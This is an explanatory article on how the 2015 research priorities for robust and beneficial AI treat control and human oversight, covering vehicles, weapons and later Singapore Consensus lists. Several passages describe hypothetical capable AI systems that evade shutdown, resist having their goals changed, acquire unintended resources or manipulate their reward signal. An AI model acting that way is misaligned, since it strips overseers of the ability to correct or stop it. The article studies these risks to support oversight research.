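# Control and human oversight in the 2015 research priorities for robust and beneficial AI

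## The document, its authors and the open letter

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) is a list of research topics that Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted to accompany an open letter, which more than 8,000 people later signed. The topics all concern how to get the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) while avoiding its hazards, and range from job losses and the liability of carmakers to the logic of machines that modify themselves. One of the technical topics is control, by which the authors meant keeping meaningful human control over a system after it begins to operate. They used the word for two rather different problems. A driver who has to take the wheel back from an automated car faces the first, and the owner of a far more capable machine that acted to prevent its owner from switching it off would face the second.

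The three authors presented their list as a continuation of earlier work, chiefly a 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. They mildly criticized AI researchers for mostly developing techniques that were neutral with respect to their use, and wanted some of that effort to go into making the results good for society.

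### The conference and the drafters

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 with Tegmark as its president, held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group, helped support it. The organizers kept the press out and applied the Chatham House rule, so nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. The public record therefore consists mainly of the programme and some of the speakers' slides.

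According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the sessions covered the economic impact of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, the "intelligence explosion" (self-improvement so fast that a machine soon far outstrips people), and law and ethics. No session was devoted to proving software correct or defending it against attackers. Questions about control came up on two days. On Sunday afternoon the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke on the intelligence explosion, and the organizers listed the "containment problem" among the questions for that session. On Monday morning other speakers discussed liability, military systems and how to ensure that autonomous systems do what people want. The priorities document puts both kinds of question under one heading. It also repeats a joke from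 the programme, that carmakers who halve traffic deaths will get lawsuits instead of thank-you notes, but gives the annual US death toll as "roughly 40,000" instead of 32,000.

It is a little unclear how much of the document came out of the conference. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, treated the research priorities as a result of the meeting. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Dewey worked, credited the first draft to the three authors and added that the text reflected many of the priorities attendees had discussed. But the bibliography of the January text lists a website accessed on 27 November 2014, five weeks before the conference opened. Some of the drafting, or at least some of the reading, was probably done before the conference, and the attendees then commented on work already under way.

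Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard AI textbook. Dewey held a fellowship on machine superintelligence and had earlier worked at Google and Intel. Tegmark was a physicist at MIT. The January text has no byline. The three names appear in a footnote on the first page, but the Oxford Martin School's listing, Dewey (2015), gives only Dewey's. The same footnote credits Janos Kramar, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, and Richard Mallah, of the firm Cambridge Semantics, with "major input". Both had helped organize the conference.

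The footnote also thanks seventeen commenters by name, "and many others". Three worked in industry: Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of Vicarious and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Seven were academic computer scientists: Tom Dietterich (then AAAI's president), Leslie Pack Kaelbling, Michael Osborne, David Parkes, Francesca Rossi, Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan. Erik Brynjolfsson and James Manyika had written on the economics of automation, Ryan Calo on the law of robots, and Heather Roff on autonomous weapons. The other three were the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group working on the safety of very capable AI.

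Several of these people commented on a text that cites their own work. The long-term control passage alone cites three works by Hibbard, a forthcoming book by Shanahan, the AAAI panel's report by Horvitz and Selman, and a paper by Horvitz on Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of AI. All seventeen were also early signatories of the letter. Their names are good evidence that senior people in AI supported the list of priorities, but much weaker evidence that any outsider had reviewed it.

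### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter (2015) has the same title as the priorities document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with "An Open Letter" added. In four paragraphs, the signatories describe recent progress in AI, say its impact on society is likely to grow, and recommend more research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial. They restate this aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and refer readers to the attached document for examples. Much of the wording in the first two paragraphs also appears in the document's introduction.

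The word "control" occurs once in the letter, in the phrase "control theory", the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. The letter contains nothing on weapons, superintelligence or switching machines off, so a person could sign it without holding any view on those subjects. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later described the signatures as "in support of the research priorities outlined here", which is a stronger claim than the letter's four paragraphs justify on their own.

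The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January, reproduces the letter in its present wording and reports over 70 signatories. (The Future of Life Institute's page gives the publication date as 28 October 2015, but the notice shows that the letter appeared earlier.) According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the count passed 5,000 soon afterwards. The counter on the letter's page has since reached 11,251.

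### How the priorities document is laid out

The short-term priorities follow a short introduction and have three parts. The first, on economics, covers forecasts of which jobs machines will take over, disruption in markets such as insurance, policies to soften the effects, and better economic measures than GDP. The second, on law and ethics, covers liability for self-driving cars, the trade-offs such cars should make, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists. The third, on computer science, sorts the ways a system may fail to perform as desired under the headings of verification, validity, security and control.

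The long-term priorities concern systems that would learn with human-like breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. This half of the document repeats the same four headings in the same order but omits economics and law. So the authors treated very capable AI almost wholly as a problem for computer scientists, even though they had just called the research interdisciplinary "by necessity". It does not cover what courts or legislatures should do about a machine that escapes its owner's control.

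Control is the last topic in both the short-term and long-term sections. The short-term passage is two paragraphs, about 125 words, on vehicles, weapons and the division of work between people and computers. The long-term passage is roughly five times as long, including two block quotations from the AAAI panel and the Stanford study. Most individual topics still get only a sentence or two. The Future of Life Institute issued a longer list of possible projects separately, as the companion survey.

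### Agents, goals and utility functions

The technical parts of the document use terms from decision theory. The document defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts in some environment. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent because its sensors detect dirt and furniture and its motors move it around the apartment. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about, such as clean floors.

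A bare goal is a crude guide, because it does not rank half-finished jobs or risky plans. A utility function does, by assigning a number to each outcome. For every action $a$ open to it, the agent multiplies the utility $U(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$ by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

It then takes the action with the highest total, its expected utility. Suppose the apartment has four rooms and the robot's utility is the number of clean rooms when the family comes home. The robot's battery is low. If it carries on, there is a 50% chance that it cleans all four rooms and a 50% chance that its battery dies after two, so the expected utility of carrying on is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. If it recharges first, there is a 90% chance that it cleans all four and a 10% chance that the family comes home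 when it has cleaned only two, so the expected utility is $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 2 = 3.8$. The robot therefore recharges first.

Nothing in this utility function refers to the battery or to staying on. The robot recharges because it can't clean the rooms with a dead battery. The long-term control passage relies on this kind of reasoning, applied to systems with many more options than a vacuum cleaner has. The short-term passage doesn't use it. That passage refers to systems, protocols and "human-computer teams", and does not contain the words "agent", "goal" or "utility".

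### Three versions

The earliest dated text is marked "last updated January 23, 2015", twelve days after the notice of the letter's launch, so the first signatories presumably saw an earlier version. The authors revised it as an article for the winter 2015 issue of AAAI's *AI Magazine*. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the number of signatures as "nearly 7000". The magazine's editor also printed the letter in that issue, among the letters to the editor, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In February 2016 the authors posted the article on the preprint server arXiv as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), and raised the figure to "over 8,000".

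The passages on control barely changed. Leaving aside citation style and quotation marks, these are the differences:

| Passage | January 2015 | *AI Magazine*, winter 2015 | Preprint, February 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of control | "wrong, can I fix it?" | "wrong; can I fix it?" | as in the magazine |
| Short term, both paragraphs | first wording | no change | no change |
| Long term: why control gets harder | "test-beds" | "test beds" | "test-beds" |
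| Long term: avoiding shutdown | first wording | no change | no change |
| Long term: acquiring resources | "another natural subgoal is" | "another natural subgoal for AI systems pursuing a given goal is" | as in the magazine |
| Long term: reshaping the environment | credit to "Hammond" | credit to Hammond and co-authors | as in the magazine |
| Long term: intelligence explosion | priorities "listed above" | priorities "listed previously" | priorities "listed above" |

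Where the magazine and the preprint differ, the preprint has the January wording. This suggests that the magazine's copy editors made those changes and the authors made the changes that appear in both versions.

Only the edit about resources affects the meaning. In January the authors reported an argument that acquiring resources is a natural subgoal, without saying for what kind of system. The later wording limits this to systems pursuing a given goal. The limit is somewhat useful because elsewhere in the document the authors mention powerful prediction systems and theorem provers, which they thought were hard to describe as agents in the standard sense. But the clarification is small, since the preceding paragraph, which is about shutdown and did not change during the year, already starts with a system that chooses actions to complete a given task.

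A change more relevant to human oversight appears outside the control heading, in the item on autonomous weapons. In January the authors asked how armed forces should fit such weapons into the chain of command so that "responsibility and liability be distributed". In the article they asked how to do this so that both "remain associated with specific human actors". The new wording rules out spreading responsibility so thinly that no particular person carries it, which the earlier wording allowed. They also added a question about whether such weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists.

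The conclusion changed most. In January it had two sentences, which covered the benefits of AI and the authors' examples of research and ended with the hope that AI would remain "aligned with human interests". In the magazine and the preprint, the authors replaced the second sentence, including that phrase, with a rebuttal. They wrote that people had called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", "but we vigorously contest this characterization". They added that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that the technology's future impact is beneficial. The January text does not mention this dispute, and the later versions do not name the critics.

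## Four kinds of failure: verification, validity, security and control

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark give each of their four computer science headings a formal definition, and all but security a colloquial question as well. Slightly shortened, these are the definitions in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*:

| Heading | Problem | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system has certain formal properties | "Did I build the system right?" |
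| Validity | Ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted | "Did I build the right system?" |
| Security | Preventing unauthorized parties from manipulating the system | none |
| Control | Giving people meaningful control over the system once it is running | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" |

The questions for verification and validity are old ones in software engineering. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, a textbook extract, traces them to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who asked "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The extract dates this to 1984, when the first issue of the magazine *IEEE Software* included his article *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (Boehm, 1984). A conference paper with a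 very similar title, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (Boehm, 1979), suggests that the questions may be a few years older. By the 1990s engineers were also asking them about a "system". *The difference between verification and validation* (2010) reproduces a text that its author drafted for NASA in that decade, which gives "Are we building the system right?" as one of the usual definitions.

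Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave no source for the questions, presumably because most computer scientists would recognize them. But they changed the tense. Boehm's engineer asks the questions while still building, when the design can be changed, and theirs asks after the system is finished. The control question needs the past tense because it only makes sense for a system that already exists.

### What the control question adds

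An engineer who can answer yes to both of Boehm's questions has no mistakes left to correct. The control question is for an engineer who has made a mistake and now has to deal with a running system. Control is the only one of the four definitions that starts from a mistake, since verification and validity are about avoiding mistakes and security is about interference by outsiders.

This is true of the definitions but not quite of the whole document. In the long-term part, under security, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* also suggests running an AI system inside a "container" as a fallback if "the problems of validity and control are not solved".

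The control question also fits its heading slightly awkwardly. Read literally, "I built the system wrong" describes a verification failure, but much of the passage on long-term control is about systems that work exactly as built and still cause trouble. The question was presumably meant to cover both kinds of mistake. The formal definition is broader still, because it doesn't require a mistake. For example, an officer who must approve every shot an automated weapon fires may have meaningful control over a weapon that works perfectly.

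### What a proof guarantees

The authors explain the difference between verification and validity with the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies the assumptions $\varphi$, then the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements $\psi$. With $E$ for the environment and $B$ for the behaviour, this is

$$\varphi(E) \Rightarrow \psi(B)$$

The designer must write down both $\varphi$ and $\psi$ before a proof is possible. For traditional software, $\varphi$ describes a computer, which the programmer knows fully, but for a robot it describes a place such as a street or living room, which the designer knows only in part.

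Suppose a manufacturer proves such a theorem about a robot vacuum cleaner. The assumption $\varphi$ is that the floor is level and everything loose on it is dirt. The requirement $\psi$ is that the robot stays upright and picks up as much loose material as it can. Even if the proof has no errors, the robot may still go wrong. According to the authors, this can happen in two ways: either $\varphi$ is false and the robot violates $\psi$, or the robot satisfies $\psi$ and people dislike the result. They add that a disliked result may itself come from a false $\varphi$ or from a mistake in $\psi$, which makes three cases in all:

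| Is $\varphi$ true? | Does the robot satisfy $\psi$? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No, because someone left the stair gate open | No | The robot falls down the stairs |
| No, because there is an earring on the floor | Yes | The robot picks up the earring |
| Yes | Yes | The robot empties its dirt container onto the floor and picks up the same dirt, over and over |

The theorem rules out only the remaining combination, in which $\varphi$ is true and the robot violates $\psi$.

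Only the dumping robot appears in the document, which takes it from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Some arithmetic shows why the robot behaves this way. Suppose the apartment has 50 grams of dirt. A robot that cleans once and stops picks up 50 grams. If it dumps the dirt and picks it up again $n$ times, its total is $50(1+n)$ grams, so nine rounds of dumping bring the total to 500 grams, though the floor is no cleaner than it was after the first pass.

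"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposes basing the requirement on how clean the floor is instead of how much dirt the robot picks up. If the robot loses a point for every gram on the floor, it loses 50 points when it dumps 50 grams and only wins those points back when it picks them up. But no proof would have shown the manufacturer that this change was needed. The paper points out that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can verify a specification the way one verifies a program. A proof needs a formal statement to check against, and there is none for what people find "beneficial" or "desirable".

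Validity therefore includes some ethics, because somebody has to decide what good behaviour is for each kind of machine. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* notes that the answer depends partly on engineering, and cites Wallach and Allen's argument that it matters how much computation a moral standard requires. If a self-driving car can't apply a standard quickly enough in an emergency, its designers may need a faster approximation.

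### One robot under four headings

The document's authors use the vacuum cleaner only to explain validity, but the same robot can have all four kinds of problem.

The first kind of failure concerns verification. The manufacturer has switched to the better requirement, that the floor be clean by six o'clock, but a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot skips every room west of its charging station. An engineer who tries to prove that the robot meets the requirement will be unable to complete the proof, and will find the bug before the robot goes on sale.

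Once the bug is fixed, the robot meets the requirement by vacuuming at three in the morning. This is a validity problem, because the manufacturer specified only a clean floor and the family also wanted to sleep through the night.

Security fails if, for example, a stranger guesses the password of the robot's app and drives the robot around to look through its camera. This can happen even if the program and the requirement contain no mistakes. In the terms of the theorem, the stranger has made $\varphi$ false, because the manufacturer assumed that only the owner would give commands. The priorities document says more generally that verification can't remove every security flaw, because it is only as strong as the assumptions behind the specification.

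The family needs control when they come home to an older model that is still dumping dirt on the carpet. They have to notice the problem, stop the robot, and install the new requirement. This is easy with a real vacuum cleaner, and any difficulty depends on whether the people are paying attention and can take over in time. With a much more capable machine, the difficulty could come from the machine itself. It picks up no dirt while it is switched off, so the old requirement gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to avoid the new requirement, since a robot that has stopped dumping dirt does very badly under the old one.

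### Goals under validity, correction under control

The long-term half of the document covers problems that a robot vacuum cleaner does not have. It puts one of these, the learning of human values, under validity, on the grounds that a machine which acts powerfully in many areas of life needs goals that cover all of them, and that nobody can write such goals down. Its example is a utility function that includes an entire body of law. Even a literal version was far beyond the techniques of 2015, and the authors thought it would work badly anyway, because legislators write laws for people who will interpret them flexibly and who already share most of the background values.

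Alternatively, a system could learn its goals. The paper's main example is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's preferences from their behavior. The paper also mentions imitating the way humans acquire ethical values, and several methods Bostrom had reviewed for specifying goals indirectly. A related worry is that a concept a machine learned in familiar situations may not keep the same meaning in radically new ones.

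"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also places reward manipulation under validity. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. The paper expects very capable systems to try to manipulate the reward signal or seize control of it, and compares this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded according to a dirt sensor might get more reward by rattling the sensor than by cleaning.

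Control covers cases in which people want to deactivate a system, repurpose it or significantly alter how it makes decisions, and the system acts to prevent them. The paper therefore separates giving a system the right goals from being able to change the system when its goals are wrong. The family never has to change the robot's requirement if the manufacturer gets it right at the first attempt, and the manufacturer can get it wrong a few times if the family can always stop the robot and change the requirement.

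By the definitions in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", most of the long-term control passage belongs under validity. The paper defines a validity failure as a system meeting its formal requirements but doing something unwanted. A system that evades its off switch to finish its task fits that definition, and so does one that acquires resources nobody meant it to have, which the paper also discusses under control. A separate heading is still useful in practice because a robot that dumps dirt is a brief nuisance, while one that evades its off switch prevents its owner from correcting any other mistake.

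### Whether the split is sound

One reason to keep goals and correction separate is that stopping a machine takes less knowledge than giving it the right goals. The family can see that the robot is making a mess long before anyone has worked out a requirement that covers earrings and noise at night. If nobody can verify a specification, some of its mistakes will show up only after the system is running.

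Another reason is that two safeguards are usually better than one. Let $W$ be the event that a system has the wrong goals, and $F$ the event that people fail to correct it. The chance that both happen is

$$P(W \text{ and } F) = P(W)\, P(F \mid W)$$

As an invented example, if a system has a 20% chance of having the wrong goals, and the chance that correction then fails, $P(F \mid W)$, is 10%, the chance of both is 2%. But suppose the system accepts correction only because it has learned to care about its owner's wishes. If it learns this badly, it will have the wrong goals and resist correction for the same reason. $P(F \mid W)$ might then be 90%, in which case the ability to correct the system lowers the risk only from 20% to 18%.

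Critics of the split could reply that a system with the right goals would accept correction anyway. If the robot's goal is to do what the family wants, seeing somebody reach for the switch gives it good evidence that the family wants it off. This seems right for such a system, but it is also the system that least needs correcting. A robot that is wrong about what the family wants may well also misunderstand why somebody is reaching for the switch.

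Another objection is that a proof might cover shutdown, which would make control a branch of verification. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" comes close to this view when, under long-term verification, it expresses the hope for a theory that would let engineers rigorously show that a system can't take certain kinds of action. For the vacuum cleaner, $\psi$ might be that the motors stop within one second whenever someone presses the switch. But a robot that spends the day under the bed, where nobody can reach it, satisfies this requirement because nobody presses the switch. The manufacturer would have to add that the robot does not evade people who want to stop it, and would then need a formal definition of evading that still lets the robot clean under the bed. The proof is useful for the wiring of the switch, but the manufacturer still has the same specification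 problem.

The remedies also overlap. Under control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests designing utility functions so that a system will not try to avoid shutdown. This is work on a system's goals, although it appears under the heading for correction. I wouldn't expect a researcher to know which heading such a project belongs under, and it probably doesn't matter much. The split is useful as a pair of questions to ask about any one system, but it is a rather poor way to divide research between departments.

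### The Singapore Consensus

Ten years later, Russell and Tegmark were on the eight-member planning committee that wrote the first draft of another list of priorities, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It covers technical safety research on general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and the agents that companies build from them. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. Singapore AISI's official notice of 8 May 2025, which has the same title, describes the result as a living document.

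Richard Mallah, who had given "major input" to the 2015 draft, is among the contributors, though Dewey is not. With this much overlap, similarities between the two lists are poor evidence that other researchers independently arrived at the same scheme.

Song and colleagues repeat Weld and Etzioni's statement, also used in the 2015 paper, that society will reject autonomous agents unless somebody can make them safe. Their glossary keeps the 2015 wording of both "did I build" questions, but it attaches "did I build the right system?" to "validation", the usual engineering term, and uses "validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Verification no longer requires a proof, since "qualitative or quantitative justifications" are enough.

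The question about fixing a badly built system is gone. Control now means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, "often in a feedback loop", so it is routine work that continues whether or not anyone has made a mistake. It is one of three areas, alongside risk assessment and development, which includes both verification and validation. Security is no longer a main heading, and attacks on a model appear mostly as something to test for during verification.

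The control area is much larger than it was in 2015. It includes:

- monitoring of users, of a system's inputs and outputs, and of what people run on computer chips
- off-switches, and override protocols that let a person or a safer system take over
- corrigibility, containment, and methods for weaker systems to oversee stronger ones
- tracking of AI systems and AI-made content across society
- research on how institutions can withstand accidents and misuse.

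Ordinary problems with stopping a system and the system's own resistance to being stopped still share one heading, as in 2015. Under off-switches, Song and colleagues discuss practical matters such as who takes over the driving when a car's system shuts down. They discuss systems that act to prevent shutdown in a separate part on very capable AI.

They also cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, which in their summary means that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. The 2015 paper does not mention this limit, which counts somewhat against the idea that correction is the easy part. The family can easily press a switch, but to know when to press it, they may need to understand what the robot is doing, which gets harder as the robot gets more capable.

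The boundary between goals and correction survived too, along with its weaknesses. Reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the intended task, is under specification and validation. So are assistance games, in which a system has to act on a user's goals while it is still uncertain what they are. Corrigibility is under control. But the authors state openly that specification and validation "intersect with the AGI control problem", and they give an example of how arbitrary a boundary can be. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons is part of the design if one counts it as part of the system, and part of the control if one counts only the language model. (The caption that makes this point gives the wrong area numbers, which rather supports it.)

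The next edition rearranged the control area again. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made societal resilience a fourth area and added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Each of these 2015 topics has changed place at least once, and containment has moved twice:

| Topic | Priorities document, 2015 | Song and colleagues, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
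|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want | Validity | Development | Development |
| Manipulating the reward | Validity | Development | Development |
| Containment | Security | Control | Development, as "sandboxing" |
| Human approval of actions | Control | Control | Companion report, as "human oversight" |
| Switching a system off | Control | Control | Companion report, as "interruptibility" |
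| Resistance to shutdown | Control | Control | Mainly risk assessment |

The 2026 control chapter has no item on off-switches or corrigibility. It focuses on monitoring, hardware that can show who is running what, and using some AI systems to check others. It explicitly excludes self-driving cars, which were the 2015 paper's test case for handing control back to people.

In the companion report, interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. Bengio and colleagues recommend building these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning and acknowledge that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while "functioning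 exactly as engineered". In the 2015 notation, such an agent satisfies $\psi$, but $\psi$ itself is mistaken, as with the robot that empties its container onto the carpet.

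## Control in the short term: people supervising vehicles and weapons

In a five-sentence passage on short-term control, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark say that it may be desirable to keep some form of meaningful human control over some safety-critical systems, "especially vehicles and weapons platforms", and that this will take technical work. They call automated vehicles a test-bed for ways of handing over control and recommend research on switching between automated driving and a human driver. They also raise the wider question of how to divide tasks between people and computers.

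The paper doesn't argue for any of this, and it hedges the first claim twice ("may be" and "some form"). The hedges are reasonable for cars. If self-driving cars halve road deaths, as in the paper's joke about lawsuits, a driver who can seize the wheel might cause more crashes than he prevents. But even if a weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would, there is still a reason to keep a person in charge of it, because somebody has to answer for the people it kills.

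The passage's three citations are all in the first paragraph, and two concern supervision in general. The sentences on vehicles and teams have no citations.

### In the loop and on the loop

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" names two arrangements, a human in the loop and a human on the loop, without defining either. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only if a person approves the shot, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it.

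Suppose a ship's radar picks up three objects 6 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 20 seconds. An officer needs 8 seconds to assess each one, or 24 seconds for all three. If the officer is in the loop, the third object reaches the ship before he can approve a shot at it. If he is on the loop, the ship's gun can start firing immediately, but it may shoot down a friendly aircraft before he has assessed it.

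Armed forces had already accepted the second risk for some purposes. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (2014) that many countries used human-supervised defensive systems, including some with automatic modes that keep ships and bases from being overwhelmed by several threats at once.

One of the two works the priorities document cites for "on the loop" uses the phrase differently. Hexmoor, McLaughlan and Tuli (2009), in *Natural human role in supervising complex control systems*, proposed "Man On The Loop" as a new name for a supervisor who does not micromanage. According to Tuli's summary, *MOTL Control Paradigm*, the supervisor changes rules that apply to every agent in a large network instead of giving orders to each one. The researchers simulated a network with no intervention, with direct commands and with these rule changes. Tuli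 reports that the rule changes shifted the agents' collective behaviour and reduced the supervisor's workload.

On the ship, a supervisor of this kind might set a rule in advance that the guns ignore anything slower than 200 metres per second. He would have a lot of influence over the whole battle, though possibly none over a particular shot. The idea is useful for anyone in charge of a thousand machines. But the evidence comes from a simulation that was not specific to any domain, so it only weakly supports claims about officers or drivers.

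### Stages and levels of automation

The other work cited there, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), is much better known. It sets out a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. On the ship, these are picking up an object on the radar, working out where it is heading, choosing whether to fire, and firing.

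For each stage, a designer then picks a level of automation. The scale has ten levels and is easiest to understand for decisions:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
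| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5 and a human on the loop to level 6. From level 7 up, the person learns about a decision only after the computer has acted on it, or not at all.

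The four stages matter because one machine can be at different levels for different stages. A ship's radar could find and track objects with no human help while the decision to fire stays at level 5. *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), likewise describes autonomy as a characteristic of a function, not of a whole machine. Asking whether a weapon is autonomous therefore means little without specifying whether the question concerns navigation, target selection or firing.

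Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work instead of just replacing it. A person who used to steer now has to watch a machine steer, which is in some ways harder. The researchers wanted designers to check how each level of automation affects a person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a human supervisor as a safeguard, because the more reliable the machine is, the less practice the supervisor gets and the less likely they are to be paying attention when it fails.

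### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The third citation supports the claim that keeping meaningful human control will need technical work. It lists UNIDIR as the author and 2014 as the year, but its title is that of a whole project, under which the institute published two short papers that year. The citation probably refers to the second, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), because its subject is the phrase "meaningful human control". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described this paper as recent on 25 November in its note *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014), so the paper was available before the Puerto Rico conference.

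UNIDIR credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British campaign group, which used it in a commentary on the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. (The group is named after a treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, and is unrelated to the EU law discussed below.) A 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense had already used the words "human control" in a definition, and also required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British policy was that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude cases where a person presses a button without knowing what they are approving.

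Article 36 also specified that the control should be over each individual attack. UNIDIR noticed that others were dropping this part, so the phrase could refer to control over a weapon, certain functions of a weapon, or single attacks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark dropped it too. Their definition of control refers only to "an AI system", which made the phrase fit cars and very capable machines but left open how much a person has to decide.

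UNIDIR found disagreement about every word of "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" might mean that a person has enough time to intervene, use judgment and call off an attack. Some people think "human control" requires an operator to make every critical decision. Others say no one needs to approve individual shots if the weapon is designed well and works reliably and predictably. The second view reduces control to verifying that the weapon meets its specification. But the specification may be inadequate, so a weapon could reliably hit the targets its designers specified even when a commander on the spot would want it to stop.

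The usual objection to the stricter view is that it condemns weapons hardly anyone complains about, such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. UNIDIR repeats an observation by Paul Scharre, one of the CNAS researchers, that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in May 2014. In its first paper, UNIDIR suggests that people tolerate such systems because they are defensive, shoot at objects instead of people, and work in places with little else around, such as open sea. It can also be unclear how much control a person has over a weapon. By most accounts, one family of systems that defends against rockets and mortar shells works automatically, but other people say that a person approves every shot.

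This suggests that limits on where and when a weapon operates can partly replace human supervision. UNIDIR mentions a precedent, a 1907 Hague convention that limited the active life of unanchored sea mines. Nobody supervises these mines, but they can hit far fewer ships if they soon become harmless. UNIDIR also asks difficult questions about such limits, such as whether armies would reactivate a weapon each time its period ran out.

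UNIDIR concludes that any attempt to deal with these weapons will have to be "primarily a social and political process" rather than a technical or legal one, so the paper is a slightly odd source for a sentence about technical work. It does support the sentence in places, such as where it raises the question of how a person could keep control when an enemy jams the radio link or when machines decide faster than people can follow.

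(There is also a small connection to the other half of the priorities document. Kristian Hammond, whose 1995 work the authors cite under long-term control, took part in the expert meetings behind both UNIDIR papers.)

The phrase "meaningful human control" also appears in the law and ethics part of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, the only place where it is in quotation marks. In the item on autonomous weapons, the authors ask how to define such control over weapons, and cite two works by Heather Roff and one by Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman on adapting the law of armed conflict. A few paragraphs later, they ask engineers to make sure that the same control "is maintained", although they have left its definition as an open question.

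The lack of a precise definition of human control may not be much of a problem for lawyers. As UNIDIR points out, the laws of war prohibit "unnecessary suffering" without defining it, and courts and armies work out the meaning case by case. An engineer who wants to prove that a weapon stays under human control can't leave the meaning open in this way, because a proof needs a formal requirement.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and cites an article by Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein. The full reference in the January text shows that this article is about "autonomous institutional arrangements" in environmental treaties, so the reading on the subject seems to have been a bit hasty. The mistake remained in the published version.

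### Taking back the wheel

For vehicles, the main practical question is whether a driver can take over in time. Researchers usually call the warning a takeover request and the time before the hazard the time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval from the start of the request until the start of manual driving. The time budget has to be at least this long. It really has to be longer, because the driver then needs to do something about the hazard:

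$$T_{\text{takeover}} + T_{\text{manoeuvre}} \leq T_{\text{budget}}$$

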